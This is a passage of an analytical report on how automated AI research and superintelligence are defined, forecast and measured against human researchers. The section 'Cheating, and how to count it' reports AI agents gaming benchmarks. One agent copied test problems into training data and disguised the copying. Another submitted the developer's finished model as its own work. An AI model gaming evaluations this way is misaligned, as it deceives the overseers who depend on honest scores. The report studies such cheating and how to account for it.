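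The choice of a research problem can't be checked against a known correct answer. Anthropic describes this choice as the main thing its AI models still leave to people, and Chen and colleagues divide it into two parts. Evaluators can test how well a model judges a proposal that somebody has already written. One benchmark took 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine learning conference and compared AI models' verdicts with those of the reviewers. All twelve leading models were too optimistic. It is harder to test how well a model comes up with proposals, or notices when a question is no longer worth asking, because anyone scoring the model would have to assume that the question is a good one. For example, a system could keep improving its results on a benchmark for years after the benchmark had stopped mattering.

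It may still be possible to automate the choice of problems. Human researchers have no answer key either, and they learn from how earlier projects turned out, both their own and other people's. An AI that could run thousands of projects might learn faster, although it would still learn slowly from projects that need a large training run. The survey also covers only published work. Leading laboratories reveal little about how they make their models, so some may have systems that do more of the job than any of these five.

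## The milestones below superintelligence

People use the phrase "automated AI research" for anything from an AI that saves a researcher an afternoon to one that no laboratory can keep up with. A system can pass several lesser milestones and earn its owners a lot of money without producing better theories or AI models than teams of experts do.

A research assistant, such as OpenAI's "automated research intern", does tasks that people assign and check. An automated coder writes all of a laboratory's software while people decide which experiments to run. An AI that replaces the researchers also chooses the problems and interprets the results, well enough for the laboratory to operate without its staff. An AI could be better than the best individual researcher and still produce less than a laboratory of three hundred people. The research-based definition requires a superintelligence to outperform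 such teams but sets no margin, so outperforming them by a wide margin is a further milestone.

| Milestone | Comparator | Scope | Required autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | the same researchers without it | tasks that people hand over | low: people choose the tasks and check the results |
| Automated coder | a laboratory's software engineers | all of the laboratory's coding | writes code without programmers, but people choose the experiments |
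| Replacement for a laboratory's researchers | those researchers, whose results it may only roughly match | all of AI R&D | full |
| Better than the best researcher | the best individual | research that one person can do | none specified |
| Research-based definition | teams of expert researchers | generating theories; conceiving, building, training and testing new AI models | enough to do the whole job without the experts |
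| Better than the best teams by a wide margin | the best teams anywhere | the same | the same |

### Working alone and working better

A company that replaces its researchers with an AI has not shown that the AI is better than they were. Suppose a laboratory's 300 researchers find improvements that cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third every year. The owners dismiss them and let an AI do all the research, and it only halves the compute each year. After three years, the AI has made training 8 times as efficient, while the researchers would have made it 27 times as efficient. The AI runs AI R&D without humans but does it worse than they did, and the owners may accept this because they no longer pay 300 salaries.

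Another AI might cut the compute to a sixth every year, a rate no human team can match, but only if a person picks its problem each month and throws out the results that don't make sense. It would be far more productive than the first AI but much less autonomous. Neither meets the research-based definition, because the experts outperform the first AI and the second still needs an expert's help.

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that AI could automate its own development without being very creative. He thinks the field advances mostly by enlarging a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it. He doesn't think AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but he considers it a safe bet that even fairly uncreative systems could improve themselves, though more slowly than systems with new insights. The systems he describes would work autonomously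 but would not need to outperform expert researchers.

Autonomy still matters greatly for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help produce better AI systems, which then do the same. Genewein and colleagues think this process could make the step from AGI to ASI explosive, particularly if the systems need no people. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that greater use of AI in research doesn't show that this process is under way. Each round of improvement has to increase the capacity for the next one, and a better component may not improve a system's general research ability. According to the paper, anyone who claims that a system improves itself autonomously should also specify where and how much people are involved.

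People may also stay involved by choice. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed company goals that included an automated AI researcher and ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop. If OpenAI achieves both, an outsider who sees people working in its laboratory won't be able to tell from that whether the AI could do the research without them.

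### The AI Futures Project's definitions

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has the most detailed set of milestones for AI R&D. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a mathematical model that forecasts when AI will reach them. The project's current definitions are as follows:

- An automated coder (AC) can do all the coding at a company that is trying to build AGI, and so replace its entire coding staff.
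- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI R&D, which makes all human researchers obsolete.
- A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is so good that the gap between it and the company's best human researcher is twice the gap between that researcher and the company's median one.
- A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
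- An ASI is better than the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

According to Daniel Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI has reached the first of these milestones, AC, when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey that asked the company's researchers a similar question, about what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. To meet the AC milestone, a company would have to be willing to give up all its software engineers permanently.

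Whether an AI passes this test depends on its weakest skill. If an AI did 95% of a company's coding brilliantly but could not find out why a training run had stalled across ten thousand chips, the company would still need its engineers, so the AI would not count as an automated coder.

The AC replaced an older milestone, the superhuman coder. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* required each superhuman coder agent to finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company also had to be able to run 30 agents for every research engineer it employed, using 5% of its compute. A company with 100 research engineers would therefore have had 3,000 agents, which could have coded as much as 90,000 copies of its best engineer if they shared the work perfectly. An AC has to be good enough to replace the engineers but doesn't have to be 30 times as fast.

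The SIAR and ASI definitions also include a number, but its meaning depends on how the gap is measured. Suppose the median researcher produces 1 unit of progress a year and the best produces 4. If the gap is a difference, it is 3 units, and a SIAR must produce 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 units a year. If the gap is a ratio, it is 4, and a SIAR must produce 4² = 16 times as much as the best researcher, or 64 units a year.

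Of the five milestones, the SAR is closest to the research-based definition. If human researchers can no longer improve an AI's results, the AI must be at least as good as any team of them, by the reasoning behind the human obsolescence test. But the SAR definition doesn't require the AI to make theories, and an AI that only equalled the best teams might satisfy it if it were also cheaper. The SIAR definition requires a wide margin, which the research-based definition doesn't, but the project measures that margin against an individual rather than a team.

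### Scales of ability and scales of self-improvement

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks AI by comparing it with individual people who have the relevant skill. The lowest level, level 0, is for software without any AI. An "emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

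Morris and colleagues apply each level separately to narrow systems, which do one kind of task, and to general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. Only a general system at the superhuman level counts as ASI. The chess program Stockfish is superhuman but narrow. R, the excellent AI researcher and poor negotiator, would probably be classed the same way, which understates R's abilities. The scale also includes no comparison with teams, so an AI that beat every individual researcher but lost to every laboratory would already be at the top level for narrow systems.

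The same paper has a separate scale for autonomy, which runs from a tool that people control completely, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to an agent that acts on its own. Greater ability makes the more autonomous roles possible, but people can still use a superhuman system as a tool.

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a paper that researchers in China posted in September 2026, ranks AI systems on a scale of how far they can improve themselves. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the scale has five levels, people lead most of the development at the lower ones, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on skills for robots and other embodied agents, summarises what appears to be the same scale, by Duan and colleagues, as running from systems that carry out improvements to systems that improve the process by which they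 improve.

That paper puts its own system at the first three of the five levels and doesn't claim the fifth. Its loop is one of a family that improve something outside the AI model, such as a library of skills, while the model stays frozen. A system can therefore be more than halfway up the scale without changing any of the model's parameters or designing a network. A high level on this scale is evidence of what a system changes and how much it directs the work, but not that it does either better than people.

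### The thresholds in company policy

Three leading AI companies have written thresholds for AI R&D into their safety policies because they expect new risks if AI begins to improve much faster than people can check it. Under the current self-improvement thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. At that level, OpenAI must tighten its security.

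The "Critical" level in OpenAI's framework means fully automated AI R&D. An AI model can reach it by being "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or by producing a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's model o1 to its successor o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. The framework gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

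These thresholds may not last much longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, said the company would change the framework to suit more capable models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, a separate category. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety reviews at each stage from training to release.

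The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has two levels for machine-learning R&D. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has substantially sped up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. The automation level is the only one of the companies' thresholds that compares AI with teams of researchers, as the research-based definition does, but it doesn't require the AI to outperform them.

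Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets its threshold at AI that causes a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress, compressing two years of progress at the average rate of 2018 to 2024 into one. The 2025 version stated this in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better training recipes. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute behind the best AI model had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years of growth in one would mean a factor of 35², or roughly 1,000. That version also had a lower threshold, an AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

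| Threshold | Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | as useful as a mid-career engineer for every researcher | help to people |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading indicator) | superhuman research-scientist agent | ability |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | a new generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | pace |
| Google DeepMind, automation | does the work of any AI research team at Google, at similar cost | ability |
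| Google DeepMind, acceleration | progress substantially faster, for example 2 times the 2020–2024 rate | pace |
| Anthropic | two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year | pace |

### When ability and pace disagree

A new generation needed twenty weeks in 2024. If people spent eight of those weeks thinking and writing code and twelve waiting for training runs and experiments, an AI that did the eight weeks' work instantly, and better than any team, would cut the total to twelve weeks and make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The AI would be superhuman but would still fail both the twofold and the fivefold test. If it also chose its experiments so well that it needed only half as many, and the wait fell to six weeks, progress would be 3.3 times as fast, enough to pass the twofold test but well short of OpenAI's fivefold test.

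AI progress can also speed up without very capable AI. A laboratory might double its chips, give every researcher a good AI assistant, and release a new generation of models in ten weeks, even though none of its AI systems could do one researcher's job alone. All three companies try to exclude such cases by counting only progress that AI causes, but that requires estimating how much the extra chips contributed.

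A pace test also produces a result late. At four weeks per generation, four months of sustained progress would include about four new generations of AI, and the first would be out of date before OpenAI could confirm that the test had been met. OpenAI acknowledges this by calling the test a lagging indicator. The superhuman research scientist milestone is supposed to give an earlier warning, but the framework doesn't define "superhuman". *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, reasonably objects that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, so OpenAI should give a criterion if it means something more. The post also objects that outside evaluators had tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement.

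The research-based definition depends on ability. An AI that beat every team under equal conditions would meet it even if a chip shortage kept progress from speeding up. Someone worried about losing control of AI has more reason to watch the pace of progress, because it determines how long people have to react.

OpenAI has also proposed a measure of neither kind. In a blog post by its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, the company called for industry-wide limits on how far AI should surpass human capabilities. As reported in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, it suggested perplexity, alongside other tests, as its nearest approximation to an IQ for AI models. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token:

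perplexity = e^L

Here L is the average loss per token, in natural logarithms. A model with a loss of 2.0 has a perplexity of about 7.4, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. It is easy to measure, but it's a poor way to compare models with people. In 2022 researchers at Redwood Research found that even fairly small language models were better than humans at guessing the next token, though those models couldn't do useful scientific work. Anyone who set a limit in perplexity would need other evidence about what a model at that limit can do.

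### A definition in a US bill

In September 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which went to the Senate's commerce committee. The bill would have the Department of Energy run a programme to test advanced AI systems. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that meets all three of these conditions, or could easily be modified to meet them: it can operate on its own for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and it may be able to change or improve its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

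The words "match" and "most" make the second condition much easier to meet than any of the all-domain definitions. An AI that performs as well as an ordinary person on most tasks, which Genewein and colleagues call AGI, could meet it. The bill instead uses autonomy and self-modification to distinguish superintelligence, so the AI that replaced 300 researchers and did worse than they had might qualify if it was also competent outside the laboratory. R might not qualify if it did badly in too many other fields, however good its AI models were.

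### Forecasts

Forecasts of "automated AI research" can seem to disagree more than they do, because forecasters have different milestones in mind. Clark put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, meaning an AI system that could plausibly build its successor on its own. He did not expect this in 2026, but thought a small AI model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two. He wrote that this would be harder for leading models because they are much more expensive and many people work extremely hard on them.

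In April 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland both moved their median dates for the automated coder earlier by a year and a half or more, partly because the latest AI models had continued a fast trend. They also moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. Three months before that, the project's new forecasting model had put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one.

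METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The model doesn't treat programming and research taste (the ability to choose good experiments) as separate skills, so the 2032 date applies to something like an automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher. The model doesn't predict how long the later step to ASI would take.

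| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | METR | 99% automation of AI R&D | about 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | automated coder | median mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | automated coder | median mid-2030, previously early 2032 |
| May 2026 | Clark | AI that could plausibly build its own successor without people | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |

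Some of the disagreement is real. Clark thinks AI will more likely than not be able to do all of AI R&D by the end of 2028, whereas Lifland thinks it probably won't have taken over even the coding by then. Their different standards explain part of this gap, since an AI might build a successor of some sort before any company would replace its last engineer with it. None of the four forecasts gives a date for an AI that outperforms teams of expert researchers.

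The dates for the automated coder depend heavily on time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Kokotajlo's median assumption is that an automated coder needs an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person a year. He lowered this from three years after seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

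Suppose the 80% horizon is one hour today. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the horizon has to double eleven times to reach that length. Kokotajlo estimates that it currently doubles every four months, and at that rate eleven doublings take 44 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take only 27 months, and if each takes 10% more, they take 74. There isn't yet enough data to tell which of these is right. According to METR's note, changing the corresponding setting in the AI Futures Project's model can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The note says the time horizon is too poorly defined to fix that setting, and that more direct measurements of how much AI speeds up the people who use it should give tighter estimates. Kokotajlo agrees that the time-horizon trend has flaws but still regards it as the best single piece of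 evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

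## How AI systems compare with human researchers so far

Nobody has published a test in which an AI and a team of experts each do the whole job of making a new AI model. Existing comparisons cover parts of the job, and the winner depends heavily on how the evaluators score the work. When a program can score an attempt within hours, the best AI systems now do better than skilled people who spend a day or a week on the same task. There is much less evidence on open questions, where someone has to judge whether a result matters, and most of it favours people.

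### Engineering against the clock

The best-known early comparison is METR's RE-Bench (2024), a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster on a GPU. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, and a program scored the results. The best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per task. The experts were slightly ahead at eight hours and scored about twice as high at 32 hours, divided among several attempts. The agents improved quickly and then levelled off, while the experts were still getting to know the problem after two hours.

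Agents can now work on longer tasks. METR later added RE-Bench to the larger set of tasks it uses to measure time horizons, the task lengths at which AI models succeed about half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) cites METR's estimates that Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours two years later. These estimates don't come from a direct comparison with people, but they suggest that the experts' advantage at eight hours has shrunk or disappeared.

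Attempts to train a small language model as fast as possible show a similar change. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best agents, even with hints, achieved only 46% of the speedup people had found. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2026 experiment by the company Prime Intellect in which agents reportedly beat the human baseline.

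Anthropic runs a similar test whenever it releases an AI model. It gives the model code that trains a small neural network and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

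Anthropic calls this superhuman, which seems fair for the task, but warns against reading the figure as a real-world speedup. The figure depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and specialists have already removed most of the waste from a leading laboratory's real training code. AlphaEvolve's improvement to the code for Gemini, for example, cut training time by 1%. Anthropic's post also doesn't give the number of people the human figure is based on or how far they would get in a month, and RE-Bench showed that the time limit can make a large difference.

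### Post-training against the developers' own versions

Rank and colleagues tested a larger part of the job. They gave each agent a small language model that had been through only the first long stage of training, and asked it to raise the model's score on one test. The agent had ten hours, one H100 chip and access to the internet, but no starter code or training data. They compared the result with the developer's finished version of the same model, which a team of experts had post-trained. Each agent was tested on all 28 combinations of four models and seven tests.

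The overall score is a weighted average in which test *i* has a weight proportional to

1 / (official score on *i* − starting score on *i*)

The developers had raised the average score from 1.7% to 29.2% on a competition mathematics test, and from 1.5% to 85.0% on function calling, which means writing a correct instruction to another program. Their gain in mathematics was about a third as large, so a point gained there counts about three times as much as a point gained in function calling.

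In March 2026 the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2, compared with 7.5 for the models it started from and 51.1 for the official versions, so it closed 36% of the gap. Much of this gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format, since the original models scored 18.1 without training when the prompt included a few worked examples. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily by fixing formats and instruction following, and to need harder methods after that.

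By November agents had improved considerably. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for one of the four models, Qwen3-4B:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Overall score | Function calling | Competition mathematics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5 | 93.5 | 15.0 | 13.6 |
| Post-trained by Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 47.0 | 16.7 | 37.2 |
| Developer's official version | 44.8 | 84.0 | 26.7 | 49.2 |

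The starting model scored 4.5 overall, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap. That isn't strictly comparable with the 36% from March, which was an average over four models. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the developer's team on function calling and lost on the other six tests. According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), several teams have also raised scores on this benchmark by adding structure around the agent, such as a shared memory or a fixed workflow. Part of such a gain may be due to the work of whoever designed the structure.

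Developers typically use thousands of GPU-hours for post-training, while the agents had ten. But the developers had to produce one model that could chat, write code, speak several languages and refuse dangerous requests, whereas the agents trained a separate model for each test. An agent raised another small model, Gemma-3-4B, to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's version, but the test did not measure whether the model got worse at other tasks. A fairer comparison would give the agent more GPU-hours and require it to submit a single model for all seven tests.

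### Cheating, and how to count it

Agents that are scored automatically may raise their score without improving the model. Rank and colleagues had an AI judge inspect each run, and gave any run that broke the rules the original model's score. In an extended evaluation, the judge flagged 23 cases across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent overall, was flagged most often, 12 times in 84 runs. In one case it put test problems into the training data and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to see. Another agent, based on Kimi K2.5, repeatedly failed to train its model and then submitted the developer's finished version instead.

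METR had the same problem when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It gave three values because the result depended on how it treated cheating, and it did not consider any of them robust. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks that take people eight hours each, and it solves 45 honestly, fails 35 and cheats on 20. Its success rate is 45% if cheating counts as failure and 65% if it counts as success.

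| Treatment of the 20 cheated tasks | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 45% | less than eight hours |
| Leave them out | 45 / 80 = 56% | more than eight hours |
| Count them as successes | 65% | well over eight hours |

Counting the tasks on which an agent cheated as failures may underestimate the agent, because it might have solved some of them honestly if it had tried. Leaving them out assumes that they were about as hard for the agent as the rest, which is doubtful because an agent probably cheats more often when honest attempts fail, as Kimi K2.5 did. Counting them as successes makes sense only for measuring how often the agent gets past the scoring program. For a comparison with human researchers, counting them as failures seems best, since a laboratory can't use a result that came from copying the answers.

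### Fixing known faults

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which agents chose their own experiments. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave them a problem from AI safety, how to train a strong AI model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The score is the share of lost performance that a method recovers:

(P − P_weak) / (P_best − P_weak)

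The score measures how much of the gap a new method closes between a weak supervisor's performance and a strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the AI agents closed 97%. If the weak supervisor scored 60 and the best possible score was 80, the strong model would score 64.6 with the humans' method and 79.4 with the agents' method.

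The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, about ten times the 80 hours that two people would work in a forty-hour week. The difference in cost may have been smaller, since the agents used about $18,000 of compute, and 80 hours of human work at $150 an hour would cost $12,000 before any compute. Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and the scoring, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to AI models of the size it sells. The agents therefore have a proven lead only on the small version of the problem.

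In August, a bigger comparison by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, covered ten faults of AI models, including deception, made-up claims and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each fault. They read the literature, proposed training methods, and tried them on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each trial had about 30 minutes on one chip, and the agents shared their results on a leaderboard for up to 48 hours.

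Twenty-eight human researchers each spent up to eight hours developing a method. They had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults, which the research team implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

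Chen, Wen and Kirchner say they don't treat this as a direct comparison because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. This was a severe handicap under the scoring rules. An idea scored zero if it damaged the model's general abilities, or if it brought no improvement on just one of the three to five tests for the fault, because the total was a geometric mean. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. With a chance to revise, a researcher whose method had slightly damaged the model's arithmetic might have fixed it by halving the step size.

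The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would look about 13 points better than it was, while the best of four human ideas would look about 5 points better. Chance would then explain a lead of roughly 8 points, far less than the 65-point lead on deception. The agents' best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so luck alone doesn't explain their results.

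In a further experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner started 30 runs from ideas by human experts and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. Good starting ideas from experts apparently matter less than many quick trials when the faults are ones people can already measure. The researchers think people should choose or build the tests, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine those methods.

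### Open questions

Peer review is the most obvious way to judge research that has no automatic score. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Its AI Scientist-v2 system had come up with the ideas, run the experiments and written the text. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. If three typical papers each had an independent 70% chance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³), and about two would be accepted on average. The result shows that the system could write a paper of ordinary workshop quality, which was new at the time, but not that it outperformed human researchers.

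Reviewers are also inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues describe two occasions when NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and the conference would have rejected about half of the accepted papers if it had repeated the process. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only those that are accepted.

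Kirgis and colleagues therefore asked better-informed reviewers, two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet published them. One paper was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was about detecting when tables of data have changed too much for an AI model's predictions to be reliable. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of each paper, with six days, $3,000 to run the model, and a separate budget for chips. Members of each group then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

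They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agents did all the engineering without human help, including large literature reviews, repairs to rented machines that kept crashing, and hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses also resembled ones the researchers had started with. But the agents tested these on small data sets they picked by hand or generated themselves, and gave up on them when the results were weak. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

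AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less instead of trying a new approach. David Africa, one of the human graders, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. The human groups had also worked for months, with far more computing time. But the graders mainly criticized the choice of data and the reasoning, and the unspent money suggests that a larger budget would not have helped much. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold. This agent spent its full $3,000 in just over two days and also produced nothing novel.

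Two papers are a very small sample, and some of the leading researchers on the project are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They say so openly and have released the reviews and one set of logs. Companies have since released stronger AI models. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI R&D. Their study is good evidence that two leading systems of mid-2026 could not do what a good academic group does in a few months, but weak evidence about what systems can do a year later.

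Anthropic has measured research judgement on a smaller scale. It selected 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, took a direction that turned out badly, and asked various AI models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred the AI's suggestion to the researcher's in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for Mythos Preview. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20% of the time. At rates of 64% and 20%, it would prefer the AI's suggestions more often than the researcher's only if more than two thirds of the researcher's decisions turned out badly. The rise from 51% to 64% is progress, but it doesn't show that the AI has better judgement than the people it works with.

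| Comparison | Human side | Result | Main inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, 2024 | 61 experts working individually | AI ahead at 2 hours, people ahead at 8 and 32 | short time limits favoured the AI |
| Anthropic's training code, 2026 | a skilled researcher for 4 to 8 hours | 52 times as fast against 4 times | people stopped after a day |
| PostTrainBench, 2026 | developers' expert teams | people ahead overall, AI ahead on some single tests | developers had more compute but a broader goal |
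| Weak-to-strong training, 2026 | two researchers for a week | AI recovered 97%, people 23% | agents worked far more hours |
| Ten faults of AI models, 2026 | 28 researchers, up to 8 hours each | AI ahead on all seven faults compared | people could not revise their ideas |
| Two unpublished papers, 2026 | two academic groups | graders rejected both AI papers | people had months, and graders knew which work was the AI's |

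Only PostTrainBench compares AI with the work of large professional teams, and the teams are still ahead overall. AI leads by a wide margin only against people who worked alone or in pairs for at most a week, so none of these studies can show that an AI outperforms a laboratory.

### The laboratories' accounts of their own work

AI companies can see how AI performs on real research, but outsiders usually can't. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that evidence on the automation of AI R&D depends almost entirely on patchy information that companies volunteer. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published more of this information than they had before.

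OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI used its own metrics to judge that it had reached this point (Fortune, 2026). People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of what the agents write.

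The agents also need human help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure doesn't distinguish brief corrections from help that saved the task, and it leaves out tasks that failed despite human help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks succeeded and excluded uncertain cases.

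By mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. This measures running time, so an agent that spends a day pursuing a bad idea counts as much as one that finds a better recipe. The number of experiments per researcher was also higher than ever, though researchers had more compute than in 2025. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than such measures suggest.

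Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published eleven days later, measures how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. None of the measured work had reached AL5, where the AI would also find the problem itself.

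Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It used its own AI models to make the ratings. An AI model might overrate Claude's work, and written records probably miss some of what people decide in conversation. These problems can't easily explain the size of the rise since February, but the exact figure of 26% is less reliable.

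"Leads" also describes how the work is divided, not how well or how fast anyone does it. If Claude did 26% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would take 74% as long, so it would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). This helps explain how the 26% fits with another Anthropic finding from the same month. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report released with the model, found no sustained twofold acceleration of AI progress, which the company's policy threshold requires.

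Staff estimates suggest a larger effect. In a March 2026 poll, 130 of Anthropic's research staff estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI, and the median answer was about 4 times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Such estimates can be wrong. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since, but people may be no better at judging how long their work would have taken without them. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from Anthropic and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the company had framed the questions.

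The research-based definition needs a comparison between the AI and the researchers, but even a perfect measurement of this kind would only compare Anthropic's researchers with and without AI.

### A trial of the full definition

A direct test would have to let human teams and AI systems do the whole research job, including choosing which problem to work on. For example, six teams of ten human experts and six separate runs of an AI system could each get six months and $10 million to find the best recipe for a general-purpose language model, without being told which part of the recipe to work on.

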